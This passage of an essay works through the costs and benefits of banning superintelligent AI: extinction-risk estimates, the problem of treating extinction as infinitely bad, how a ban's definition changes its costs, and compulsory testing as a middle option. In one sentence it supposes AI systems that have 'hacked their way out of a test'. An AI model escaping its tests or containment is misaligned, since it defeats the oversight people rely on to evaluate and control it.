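The rule is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. The survey supports their argument, since adding a few words to the question doubled the median estimate. But a government that decides not to ban something is also acting on a guess about p, even if it never states that guess.

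Some people would count human extinction as infinitely bad. Any chance of it, however small, would then justify any ban. That can't be right, because a ban could conceivably lead to extinction too, for example by delaying an AI that would have stopped a pandemic. The same rule would then justify prohibiting the ban.

Both p and F depend on how "superintelligence" is defined, so each proposed wording needs its own calculation. A ban that covers ordinary office software has a high F, and most of what it stops is harmless. A ban limited to systems that have already hacked their way out of a test has a lower F and probably a higher p.

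The rule also offers only two choices, and the two people who disagreed about a ban at a 5% risk might both accept a third. Suppose compulsory testing would cost a hundredth as much as a ban and prevent half of the catastrophes. The man who opposed the ban should then support testing at any risk above about 0.2%, which includes 5%. The woman who favored the ban should support testing too if she can't get the ban.
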